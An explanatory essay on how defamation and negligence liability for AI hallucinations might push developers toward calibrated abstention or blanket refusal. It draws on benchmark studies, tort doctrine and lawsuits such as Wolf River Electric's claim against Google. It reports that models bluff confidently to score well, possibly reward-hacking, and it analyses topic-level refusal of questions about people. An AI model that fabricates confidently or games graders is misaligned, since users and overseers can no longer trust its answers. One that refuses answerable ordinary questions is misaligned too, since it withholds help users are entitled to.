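# Legal liability for false AI statements and whether it teaches models to abstain or to refuse

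## Why language models guess, and what the law says about false claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow other words. Sometimes they produce specific, plausible statements that are false, such as a court case that never existed or a birthday that is off by six months. Researchers call these hallucinations. When the false statement is an accusation against a real person, that person may be able to sue the company behind the model, usually for defamation, the branch of law that protects reputation.

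Lawsuits cost AI companies money even when they win, and people disagree about how that cost affects the models. Some expect developers to build models that say "I don't know" when they are unsure and answer otherwise. Others expect developers to choose the cheaper option of stopping their models from talking about people. The cost may also be too small, or lawsuits too unlikely, to change anything. Judging between these views requires knowing why models guess and which false statements can lead to costly lawsuits.

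### Errors that begin in pretraining

Much of the debate starts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They first describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

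Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to an enormous body of text so that its output statistically resembles that text. In post-training, they adjust it to be more useful and, among other things, more truthful. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true, so mistakes in the training text do not fully explain hallucinations.

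Their proof goes by way of a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and as invalid if not. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor, set mostly by how badly it sorts:

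error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements appear in the real text.

For a birthday, the two subtracted terms are small. One is the ratio of the two acceptable answers, the correct date and "I don't know", to the 364 wrong dates, which is about half a percent. The other, δ, is small after ordinary pretraining, because if it were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve the fit, and the optimizer would already have done that. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from a false one, so the model sorts at chance, with an error rate of one half. Doubling that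 rate and subtracting the two small terms gives nearly one. Where the training text would have given a date, the model therefore gives one too, and it is nearly always wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own post about the research, compares this to training an image classifier on photographs of pets labelled with each pet's birthday. The classifier would go on making errors however advanced it was, since nothing in the picture predicts the date. Spelling follows patterns, which is why large models rarely misspell. (The preprint also derives a lower bound on hallucination from the share of facts that appear only once in training.)

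A better model fixes some hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the same company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and found the one D. But a better model cannot supply a birthday that was never in its training text.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid false claims, but it would be a poor imitation of its training text, in which people mostly do answer questions. Kalai and colleagues construct a well-calibrated model that, on a question it has never seen, answers "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. Their theorem is about models that match their training text, and they state explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only for those models. A lookup table with a calculator attached would never hallucinate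 if it answered "I don't know" to everything it didn't cover. Post-training could in principle push a model toward that behavior.

### Why the guesses survive

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, meaning a reply such as "I don't know" that declines the particular question. Under that rule, a guess can never score below an abstention, and the best available guess always has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove this as their Observation 1. There are finitely many possible responses and at least one is graded correct, so at least one must have some chance of being right, and giving that response has an expected score above 0. A guess at someone's birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being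 right, but its expected score is still higher than an abstention's.

The proof does not depend on how the model works. It also covers models that search the web, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds no answer.

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, drawn from two leaderboards plus SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric may still favor bluffing, because a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

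Benchmarks affect models indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that developers want good scores and train their models accordingly. A model that expresses uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few specialized hallucination tests will achieve little while the main scoreboards stay the same.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

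As a remedy, they propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in each question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With this penalty, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) if it answers. The score is zero when p equals t, positive when p is higher, and negative when p is lower. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence, and "I don't know" is the better reply wherever that score is negative.

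| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% sure | Expected score, 80% sure | Expected score, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. This is a slip, since 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

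A model that follows the rule abstains when, and only when, its chance of being right falls below the threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. This can be called calibrated abstention. Negative marking is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that the mainstream benchmarks should adopt it. A single model can then adapt to the stated threshold and be best at every setting. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one are each best under some penalty, so neither is better overall. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the paper, Vempala says the penalty can be "as negative as you want" and the target can change with the context.

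OpenAI's post illustrates what accuracy scores conceal by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The benchmark grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others apply the penalties from the previous table to them.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
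|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | −201 | −56 |
| Net score, penalty 9 | −651 | −212 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly ahead, though it was wrong nearly three times as often. The newer model gave up two correct answers per hundred and avoided 49 wrong ones, which suggests that it mostly held back on questions it would have missed. (They are different models, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

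A model that never answered would score 0, which beats both models' scores in the bottom rows at every penalty shown. Neither model had been told of a penalty, and gpt-5-thinking-mini might have answered fewer questions if it had. Still, when a model is right on fewer than half of the questions it attempts, a penalty on errors gives its developer two ways to improve the score. The developer can make the model better at judging its own answers or simply stop it from answering.

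Some evaluators have since begun to penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Scores range from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same benchmark. But *AA-Omniscience* is a specialized test, and Kalai and colleagues thought such tests would not be enough by themselves.

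The size of the penalty is harder to set than its form. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their framework also treats all errors alike, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a false report of a conviction, and a biography with one falsehood counts the same as one with ten.

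Liability might fill this gap. A court that awards damages for a false statement considers the details a benchmark designer lacks: what the statement was, whom it concerned, who read it and what followed. But the prompt doesn't state the amount of those damages. Courts impose them long after the model answers, if at all, and developers have to guess the amount in advance.

### Is the scoreboard really to blame?

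Like benchmarks, training on human preferences rewards models for bluffing. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they like, and developers tune the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people comparing answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Changing how every benchmark is graded would not remove this incentive. Customers may well share this preference. KRWG (2026), a public radio station summarizing a news story in *Science*, predicted that users would abandon a chatbot that kept saying "I don't know" for one that gave a definite but wrong answer. It also reported the view of Hao Peng, of the University of Illinois, that even models trained to say "I don't know"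 are likely to game the scoring.

Observation 1 establishes that guessing is the best policy under binary grading, but not that binary grading is why actual models guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two by experiment. The study tries to separate them by putting 900 questions about case law and scientific and medical literature to open-weight models at several stages of training. Base models, which had only been pretrained, fabricated citations 4.8% of the time, and post-trained models did so 56.7% of the time. Adding a request for citations to the prompt sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the base models as a group.

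These results are partly consistent with post-training rewarding bluffing. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting the data, that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. A more mundane explanation fits the results too, which is that post-training makes models follow instructions, so they produce a citation when asked for one. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and according to the study, settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

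Kalai and colleagues could accept most of this with little change to their argument. Human raters who mark down hedging also penalize "I don't know", so the same remedy would apply. That remedy doesn't require a model that knows everything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives three complementary explanations of hallucination, one of which rests on a proof that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. OpenAI responds to claims that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and that knowing its limits can be easier than knowing the facts. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how confident it should be in its answer.

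*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the reward matters. It reports that training with a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If models guess less when developers penalize errors in training, it matters much less for liability whether benchmarks or human raters first rewarded guessing.

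### Which falsehoods the law charges for

Defamation is a claim for injury to reputation by a false statement of fact. It includes libel, which is written, and slander, which is spoken. In the United States, where most of the lawsuits over AI output have arisen, it is a matter of state law within limits set by the Constitution, and the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* warns that the details often vary from state to state. The usual list of elements comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. As EFF's *Defamation* sets them out, a claimant must typically prove:

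- a false and defamatory statement about the claimant;
- publication of it to a third party, without a privilege that excuses it;
- fault on the part of the publisher, amounting at least to negligence;
- resulting harm, unless the statement is of a kind that the law treats as actionable without proof of harm.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed a sharp fall in sales. Former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google's search results that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceiving buyers, and that it had agreed to settle. There had been no such lawsuit. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), written by London barristers, recounts the case and notes that the false text came from Gemini, Google's AI. On those facts, customers read a false statement about the company, and the cancelled contracts are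 a measurable loss. That leaves mainly fault in dispute.

Most hallucinations would fail the test for defamation at the outset. A wrong birthday, for example, is false but does not make anyone think worse of the person. New Jersey's highest court held in *Decker v. Princeton Packet* (1989) that a newspaper's mistaken report of a woman's death was not actionable. Opinions also fail the test, and truth is a complete defense even if the statement is hurtful. The statement must also be recognizably about the claimant.

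Courts have been reluctant to impose liability for false statements that injure people in other ways, at least when the statements appear in books. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two foragers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. Tone writes for FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, and would like courts to treat chatbots in much the same way; the plaintiffs in many pending lawsuits are asking them not to. If the older cases hold, liability will be highest for false statements about identifiable people and companies, and close to zero for many others.

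### How much fault a claimant must prove

Whether a speaker is liable for a false statement can depend on the fault standard, which is what the claimant has to prove about the speaker's conduct. American law has used three such standards.

Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault. This was roughly the position at common law before 1964, when a defendant could be liable even after taking care. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a casebook chapter, the target of a plainly defamatory statement had to show only that the defendant had published it without privilege, and that it had caused financial loss or belonged to a category where the court would presume damage.

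In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 award that an Alabama jury had given a public official over a newspaper advertisement containing factual errors. The justices reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate, and that speakers who fear ruinous damages will withhold true statements as well as false ones. Public officials, and later public figures, have since had to prove "actual malice", a legal term that has nothing to do with spite. Justia's *Defamation Law* defines it as knowing that the statement was false or showing reckless disregard for whether it was.

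Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The UK Human Rights Blog expects the same standard to apply to Wolf River, so it rates the company's chances as good.

These standards were made for human writers, and they fit awkwardly when no employee wrote or read the sentence. Negligence carries over fairly well, since a court can ask whether a developer took reasonable care in building and testing the model. Actual malice is harder to apply because it depends on somebody's state of mind about a particular statement, and perhaps nobody at the company knows the statement exists until someone complains. A complaint that identifies a specific false output, which lawyers call notice, makes the company aware of it.

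### Who publishes a chatbot's words

In defamation law, "publication" means communicating a statement, intentionally or negligently, to at least one person other than its target. The UK Human Rights Blog, drawing on the American law professor Eugene Volokh, concludes that every chatbot reply is a publication to the user who receives it, and that repeating the statement to other people on other occasions can create new claims. A person who asks a chatbot about themselves and shows nobody the answer therefore has no claim over it.

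An AI company might be treated as a distributor, like a bookshop or newsstand. Distributors do not write what they sell, and they are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. Internet companies have stronger protection. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a social-media post ordinarily has to sue the author, not the platform. According to the blog, Section 230 probably does not cover AI output, because the model composes the text itself rather than passing on a third party's words. If so, the developer is more like a newspaper than a newsstand. Even if it were treated as a distributor, a developer that was notified of a defamatory statement and did nothing could be liable.

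The law is less settled on whether a company is liable only if readers believe the statement. The blog argues that disclaimers about possible errors do not protect a company, since the law has long held people liable for passing on rumors that everyone knows may be false. But it also reports that a judge dismissed a radio host's claim over ChatGPT output because the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it.

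### Silence, and two ways of keeping it

A model that gives no answer avoids these risks, because a claimant needs a false statement and its publication, and "I don't know" provides neither. The wording of a refusal matters a little, because American courts ask whether the words would reasonably appear to state or imply a fact. "I can't discuss her fraud conviction" implies that she was convicted, which is false if she wasn't. But a plain refusal is about as safe as anything a company can publish.

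Declining to answer is equally safe under the law whatever the reason, and this may be the law's most important feature for predicting what developers will do. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for Adam Kalai's employer, the title of his doctoral dissertation, and his date of birth. The model is 99% confident of the employer (OpenAI), 70% confident of the title, and has no information about the date. Under calibrated abstention, it names the employer and says it does not know the date of birth. Whether it gives the title depends on how heavily errors are penalized: it answers if the confidence threshold is 0.5 and declines if it is 0.75. A later version with better information will answer more.

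Under topic-level refusal, the model declines all three questions because they are about Kalai, or because they are about a person. It withholds both Kalai's birthday and Kalai's employer, even though the employer is listed on the first page of the preprint. Giving the model better information would not change this, because the refusal depends only on the subject of the question.

Both models avoid false statements about Kalai, so their error rates don't distinguish them. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is a better measure, but a model with very little information about a person should have low coverage for that person. The two models differ in how they respond to questions they could have answered correctly, and measuring that difference requires a way to test whether a model could have correctly answered the questions it declined.

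## The case that liability would reward saying "I don't know"

The strongest argument for liability is that court awards would add the penalty for false answers that binary grading leaves out, with the amount based on the harm done. Whether a company would then let its model abstain depends on how that penalty compares with what the company earns from an answer.

### How much a false claim has to cost

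Suppose a company earns b from a correct answer, loses L on a false one, and gets nothing for "I don't know". L is the expected liability, meaning the legal cost of a false claim multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

p > L / (b + L)

When b = 1, this is the exam rule. If L is a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, the threshold is t.

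Some invented figures show how much the threshold depends on L. Suppose a correct answer earns 5 cents and a defamation claim costs $50,000 to defend and settle. If one false accusation in 10,000 leads to a claim, L is $5 and the threshold is 5/5.05, or about 0.99, so the model should make an accusation only when it is 99% sure. If only one in 10 million leads to a claim, L is half a cent and the threshold drops to about 0.09. The company then earns the most by letting its model make any accusation with more than about a 9% chance of being true, including ones that are probably false.

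L can stay the same when lawsuits are rarer if the losses are larger. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor, is seeking over $100 million from Google, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If a company expected to lose that much once in every 20 million false claims, L would again be $5.

The formula assumes that a false answer earns nothing. But users often fail to notice an error, and then the company earns b from it just as it would from a true answer. Answering is now worth b − (1 − p)L, and it pays when

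p > 1 − b/L

The table compares the two thresholds, with b still at 5 cents.

| Expected liability L | Threshold if users notice errors | Threshold if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| $0.005 | 0.09 | none: every guess pays |
| $0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| $0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| $5.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Whether users notice matters a great deal when L is low but hardly matters when L is high. If L is below b, the company profits even from an answer that is certain to be wrong, so an L that small does not deter wrong answers.

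A company can face an enormous legal bill and still have no reason to change. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous AI summaries every second, based on a 10% error rate and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This is probably too high, since it assumes a summary for every search. At half a cent each, those errors would cost about $2.5 billion a year. But if each summary earned 5 cents, whether or not it was correct, Google would still profit from every error. The case for liability therefore depends on the liability per error (L) being well above the earnings per answer (b), which is plausible for accusations against people who can sue but much less so for most other falsehoods.

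### Who wants companies to pay

Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders argue that a company is liable for errors in summaries written by people it hires. If using software lets it escape that liability, they say, it has a reason to replace its writers, lawyers or doctors even when the software is worse. They cite Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's summary falsely identified as a sex offender. They would be glad to see Google forced to invest until such errors are exceedingly rare, and they accept that some uses of AI may stop being profitable.

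Their argument is about accuracy, and they don't discuss abstention. A company can become more accurate by improving the model, by having it abstain more, or by withdrawing the product. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* notes that Google could remove its summaries from Germany, where a Munich court held it liable for them. It adds that a chatbot company can't easily do the same, because generated answers are its whole service. Some chatbot companies might leave the country. Those that stay seem to have more reason than a search company to improve their model's behavior.

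Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, object to companies that claim the privileges of a speaker without the responsibilities. In defending a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI invoked the First Amendment and also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Character.AI told a federal court in Florida that its chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive, and that product-liability law did not apply because it sold a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, likewise calls on American courts to hold the companies responsible.

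### Negligent falsehoods

An older proposal, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), covers abstaining in much more depth. It says AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false.

Evaluators would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. They would then ask whether AI systems that existed when the statement was made could have done better with the information available then. They could test this by putting comparable systems in the same situation. In the paper's example, a sales bot says that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, one part of it. If nearly all comparable systems would have said something much more truthful, or "I don't know", the bot's claim was negligent.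 The comparison is with AI in general because a company could otherwise excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak model.

A system can meet this standard by declining to answer or by noting its uncertainty. Evans and colleagues therefore argue that the standard is achievable, since a system only has to identify which questions it can answer. They would also make sanctions rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood. Much like the exam rule, their proposal would penalize confident errors heavily but would not penalize admitting ignorance.

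The paper gives less support to defamation suits than this suggests. Defamation law depends on harm to reputation, but Evans and colleagues argue against making harm the test, because tracing a statement's consequences takes a lot of work and misses people who were harmed indirectly or never found out that they were deceived. They also expect existing law to reach AI speech only indirectly, since it often requires an intention to deceive and was written for people who choose their own words. They would prefer to have certifiers test systems before release and adjudicators rule on disputed statements afterward. Someone who favors liability can use their definition, but would still have to persuade courts that reasonable care includes avoiding negligent falsehoods.

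Evans and colleagues also saw that a system that makes no statements satisfies any standard of truthfulness. They propose that developers aim as well for a system that gives true answers when asked, but the minimum standard would almost never require it to answer. The pressure to be useful therefore has to come from elsewhere. They expect it to come from irritated users when a system adds too many caveats.

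### Negligent design

American tort law already allows negligent-design claims, in which the claimant argues that the company should have used a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury.

The threshold formula fits strict liability best, because the company then pays for every defamatory falsehood, however careful it was. Under a negligence standard, a company that has taken reasonable precautions pays only its legal defense costs for the errors that remain. Its incentives depend on what courts count as reasonable precautions. If these include abstaining when unsure, a company whose model isn't built to do so pays for the resulting falsehoods.

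In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel applies law and economics to these choices, separating the incentive to take precautions from the incentive to limit the activity itself. Abstaining when unsure is a precaution, while refusing a whole subject reduces activity. In standard law and economics, strict liability encourages both precautions and less activity, while negligence mainly encourages precautions. Negligence is therefore the more promising standard for anyone who wants models to keep answering what they know, provided courts apply it predictably.

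Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* tentatively argues that a chatbot company could meet even the demanding standard of actual malice if it had notice of a particular false output and refused to act. For negligence claims, *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, draws on product liability to suggest checking that any quotation the program gives actually exists in its training data. Another post, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, calls the threat of liability an important way to push innovators toward safer designs. Volokh is also skeptical of blanket immunity where a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The blog gives a reason to expect more harm as models become more reliable, because people will more often reject a job applicant or a contractor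 after a single query.

Other scholars would use similar legal tools. *Bots Behaving Badly*, by Brown, proposes a products-liability approach to defamation by chatbots. A review in Jotwell pairs it with Bambauer's article on duties of care when false AI statements lead to physical injury. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence as the main tort for governing how companies develop and release large general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan focuses on physical injury and values negligence for its flexibility, though most earlier scholars of AI liability preferred other rules.

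Deciding what counts as carelessness is hard. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued over ChatGPT's output, argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew its models hallucinate. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, a law clinic replied in a brief that, on this view, hardly anyone could deploy generative AI. The clinic preferred to ask whether a different design would have reduced the risk without undermining the tool.

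Calibrated abstention looks like a reasonable alternative design, at least for short factual questions. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) lists not answering when the model doesn't know as a design option, alongside retrieving documents and learning from human feedback. A claimant's lawyer could also quote OpenAI's comparison, in which the model that abstained more made far fewer errors and lost few correct answers. A jury might not agree, and Volokh worries that lay juries will misjudge which designs were feasible.

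### From a court award to a trained model

A judgment against a company changes its model only if somebody turns the expected cost of liability into a test score, a training reward or a filter.

The easiest place for a company to start is probably an internal test. It writes questions about real people, deducts points for false answers at a rate its lawyers consider realistic, and compares candidate models before release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that scores guide the choice of data, architecture and algorithms, and influence which models companies deploy. In an experiment on how a penalty could change those choices, they gave four leading models a crude safeguard, in which the model produces two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. On SimpleQA,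 the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a company choosing by accuracy would drop it. With a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same reversal.

Legal costs would reward saying "I don't know" only if lawyers could roughly estimate how many points a test should deduct for a false answer, and they have little evidence to go on. Wolf River's case went back from federal court to the Minnesota courts only in January 2026, and nobody yet knows what it is worth. The test score would also have to affect the decision to release a model. A product manager may well accept a poor score on questions about people if the model leads on coding.

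Developers can penalize false answers more directly in training, by subtracting the penalty from the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models trained with heavier penalties on a set of logic puzzles made fewer errors and were right more often when they did answer. Penalties stated only in the prompt had much less effect. The leading models of the time typically abstained on under 1% of questions, even after severe warnings, and got more than 10% wrong. This suggests that developers have to apply the penalty during training.

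But a logic puzzle has a known answer, whereas to penalize a false claim about a private individual, the developer first has to find out that it is false. The people who rate answers usually can't tell, and a reward model trained on their preferences may simply reward the confident prose they like. Complaints provide some reliable examples, but only of falsehoods that somebody saw and objected to.

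A company can check answers against sources without retraining the model. The Munich court thought Google capable of such checks. Wolf River's complaint alleges that the sources Google cited did not support its statement, and if so, a working check should have caught it. These checks are less useful when the source is wrong or when there is no source. The company must also decide whether the product says "I don't know", drops the subject or does something else when an answer fails the check.

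Insurance might put a price on errors before they happen, which courts can't do. An insurer that set premiums by a model's measured error rate would give the developer a steady reason to lower that rate. Volokh worries that insurers may decline to cover AI companies at all, given the cost of defending every claim and the risk of mistaken verdicts. The richest companies could then cover their own losses, while new competitors might not be able to. A flat premium wouldn't help either, because the company would save nothing by making fewer errors.

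### Do costlier errors produce a calibrated model?

Even if developers bear the full cost of false claims, they still need a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people and gets 90 right, with b at 5 cents and L at $5. The right answers earn $4.50 and the wrong ones cost $50. If the model can pick out 60 answers that are all correct, giving only those earns $3. If one of the 60 is wrong, the company loses about $2. If the model's confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong, the best policy is to answer none of the questions.

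A high L therefore requires a confidence signal good enough to separate answers that are 99% likely to be right from those that are 95% likely.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models didn't require more confidence before answering as the stated penalty for errors increased, and kept answering when abstaining was the better choice. They may still have had a usable sense of their own uncertainty. The study also tested deciding outside the model whether to answer, by applying the optimal rule to the model's stated confidence and the known penalty. A developer could do the same, but the decisions would be only as good as the stated confidence.

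The penalty also has to apply to errors of all kinds if the model is to become more careful in general. Defamation law is much narrower, and a developer responding to it would set a confidence threshold near 0.99 for accusations and leave everything else alone. This would still be calibrated abstention, since the threshold is supposed to depend on the penalty for an error, but it would not make the model more likely to abstain when unsure about birthdays or drug doses.

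The model would also have to recognize which statements would be expensive to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could measure how well models judge the severity of an error. Volokh doubts that an AI can reliably tell a private person from a public figure, a distinction that affects the fault standard. A cautious developer might therefore apply the strictest threshold to everyone.

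Broader liability would penalize false statements more evenly. The Volokh Conspiracy considers extending claims based on notice and negligent design to false information, such as an invented quotation from a reputable medical source, that leads to other injuries. Lawfare published an argument for treating AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposes narrowing liability instead. An AI provider would lose Section 230 protection only under several conditions, including proof of concrete injury and the provider's failure to act within a reasonable time after notice. That would give companies a reason to deal with complaints quickly. But a falsehood that nobody had yet reported would create no liability, so L would be zero when the model first answers or abstains.

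## The case that liability would reward refusing to discuss people

A company that has to pay for false accusations could also respond by making its model refuse to discuss people. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that if nobody can know in advance what a model will output about someone, liability may lead developers to build systems that only praise people or produce nothing about them. Such a system would be a poor history tutor and might conceal the truth about a sexual predator.

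The warning comes from scholars who support some liability. Henderson and colleagues are troubled that AI companies may escape defamation claims almost entirely. ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false claim that one of them, the law professor Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because Lemley writes academic articles about the subject. They would hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech, and they worry about a blunter rule.

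### Only accusations are expensive

Unlike the exam rule, defamation law penalizes only damaging falsehoods about an identifiable person or company. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a local roofer is trustworthy. The table shows whether the roofer would have grounds to sue for defamation.

| Chatbot's reply | If the roofer is honest | If the roofer is a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer has defrauded customers | Yes | No |
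| The roofer has an excellent record | No | No |
| No answer | No | No |

False praise of a roofer could cost the user a lot of money, but the roofer won't sue over it, as they might over a false accusation. Other branches of law do occasionally impose liability for false praise. Henderson and colleagues cite *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), in which California's highest court found a school district liable for negligently vouching for a principal who was a sexual predator. A user misled by a chatbot would have to persuade a court to extend that duty to an AI company, and the foragers who sued the publisher of their mushroom guide failed to establish a similar duty.

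True accusations can also cost a developer money. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court feared that speakers would withhold true statements too, which lawyers call the chilling effect. Justice Brennan attributed it to doubts about proving the truth in court and to the expense of trying. A developer whose model is right about the fraudulent roofer may still have to pay lawyers to prove it, whereas praise and silence don't carry that expense. A developer could therefore save on legal fees by suppressing accusations even if its model never made a mistake.

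### Taking more care or doing less

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses drivers who might hit pedestrians to illustrate the distinction between taking care and limiting an activity, which Sarel applied to chatbots. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives them no reason to skip a trip they would take on a whim. Strict liability makes them pay for every accident, so they take only the trips that are worth the risk.

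In Shavell's analysis, the reduction in driving is good because strict liability makes the driver weigh the full cost of each trip against its full benefit, which leads to the right number of trips. This holds only if the driver receives that benefit, and a publisher receives only part of the benefit of a true story. Readers pass the news on for free, other papers repeat it, and people gain when corruption is exposed even if they don't buy the paper. If publishers bear all of the harm and collect only some of the benefit, they will publish too little.

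In *Optimal Liability for Libel*, Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002) work out what a newspaper would do as damages rise. In their example, the newspaper gets a tip that a politician is having an affair, from a source who is right 70% of the time. Publishing earns it $50,000, whether or not the story is true. Before publishing, it can pay an investigator $10,000, which raises the share of its published stories that are true to 88%, or $20,000, which raises it to 94%. It pays damages for each false story it publishes.

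| Damages for a false story | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|
| Below $115,741 | Publish without checking |
| $115,741 to $238,095 | Spend $10,000 on checking |
| $238,095 to $357,143 | Spend $20,000 on checking |
| Above $357,143 | Publish nothing |

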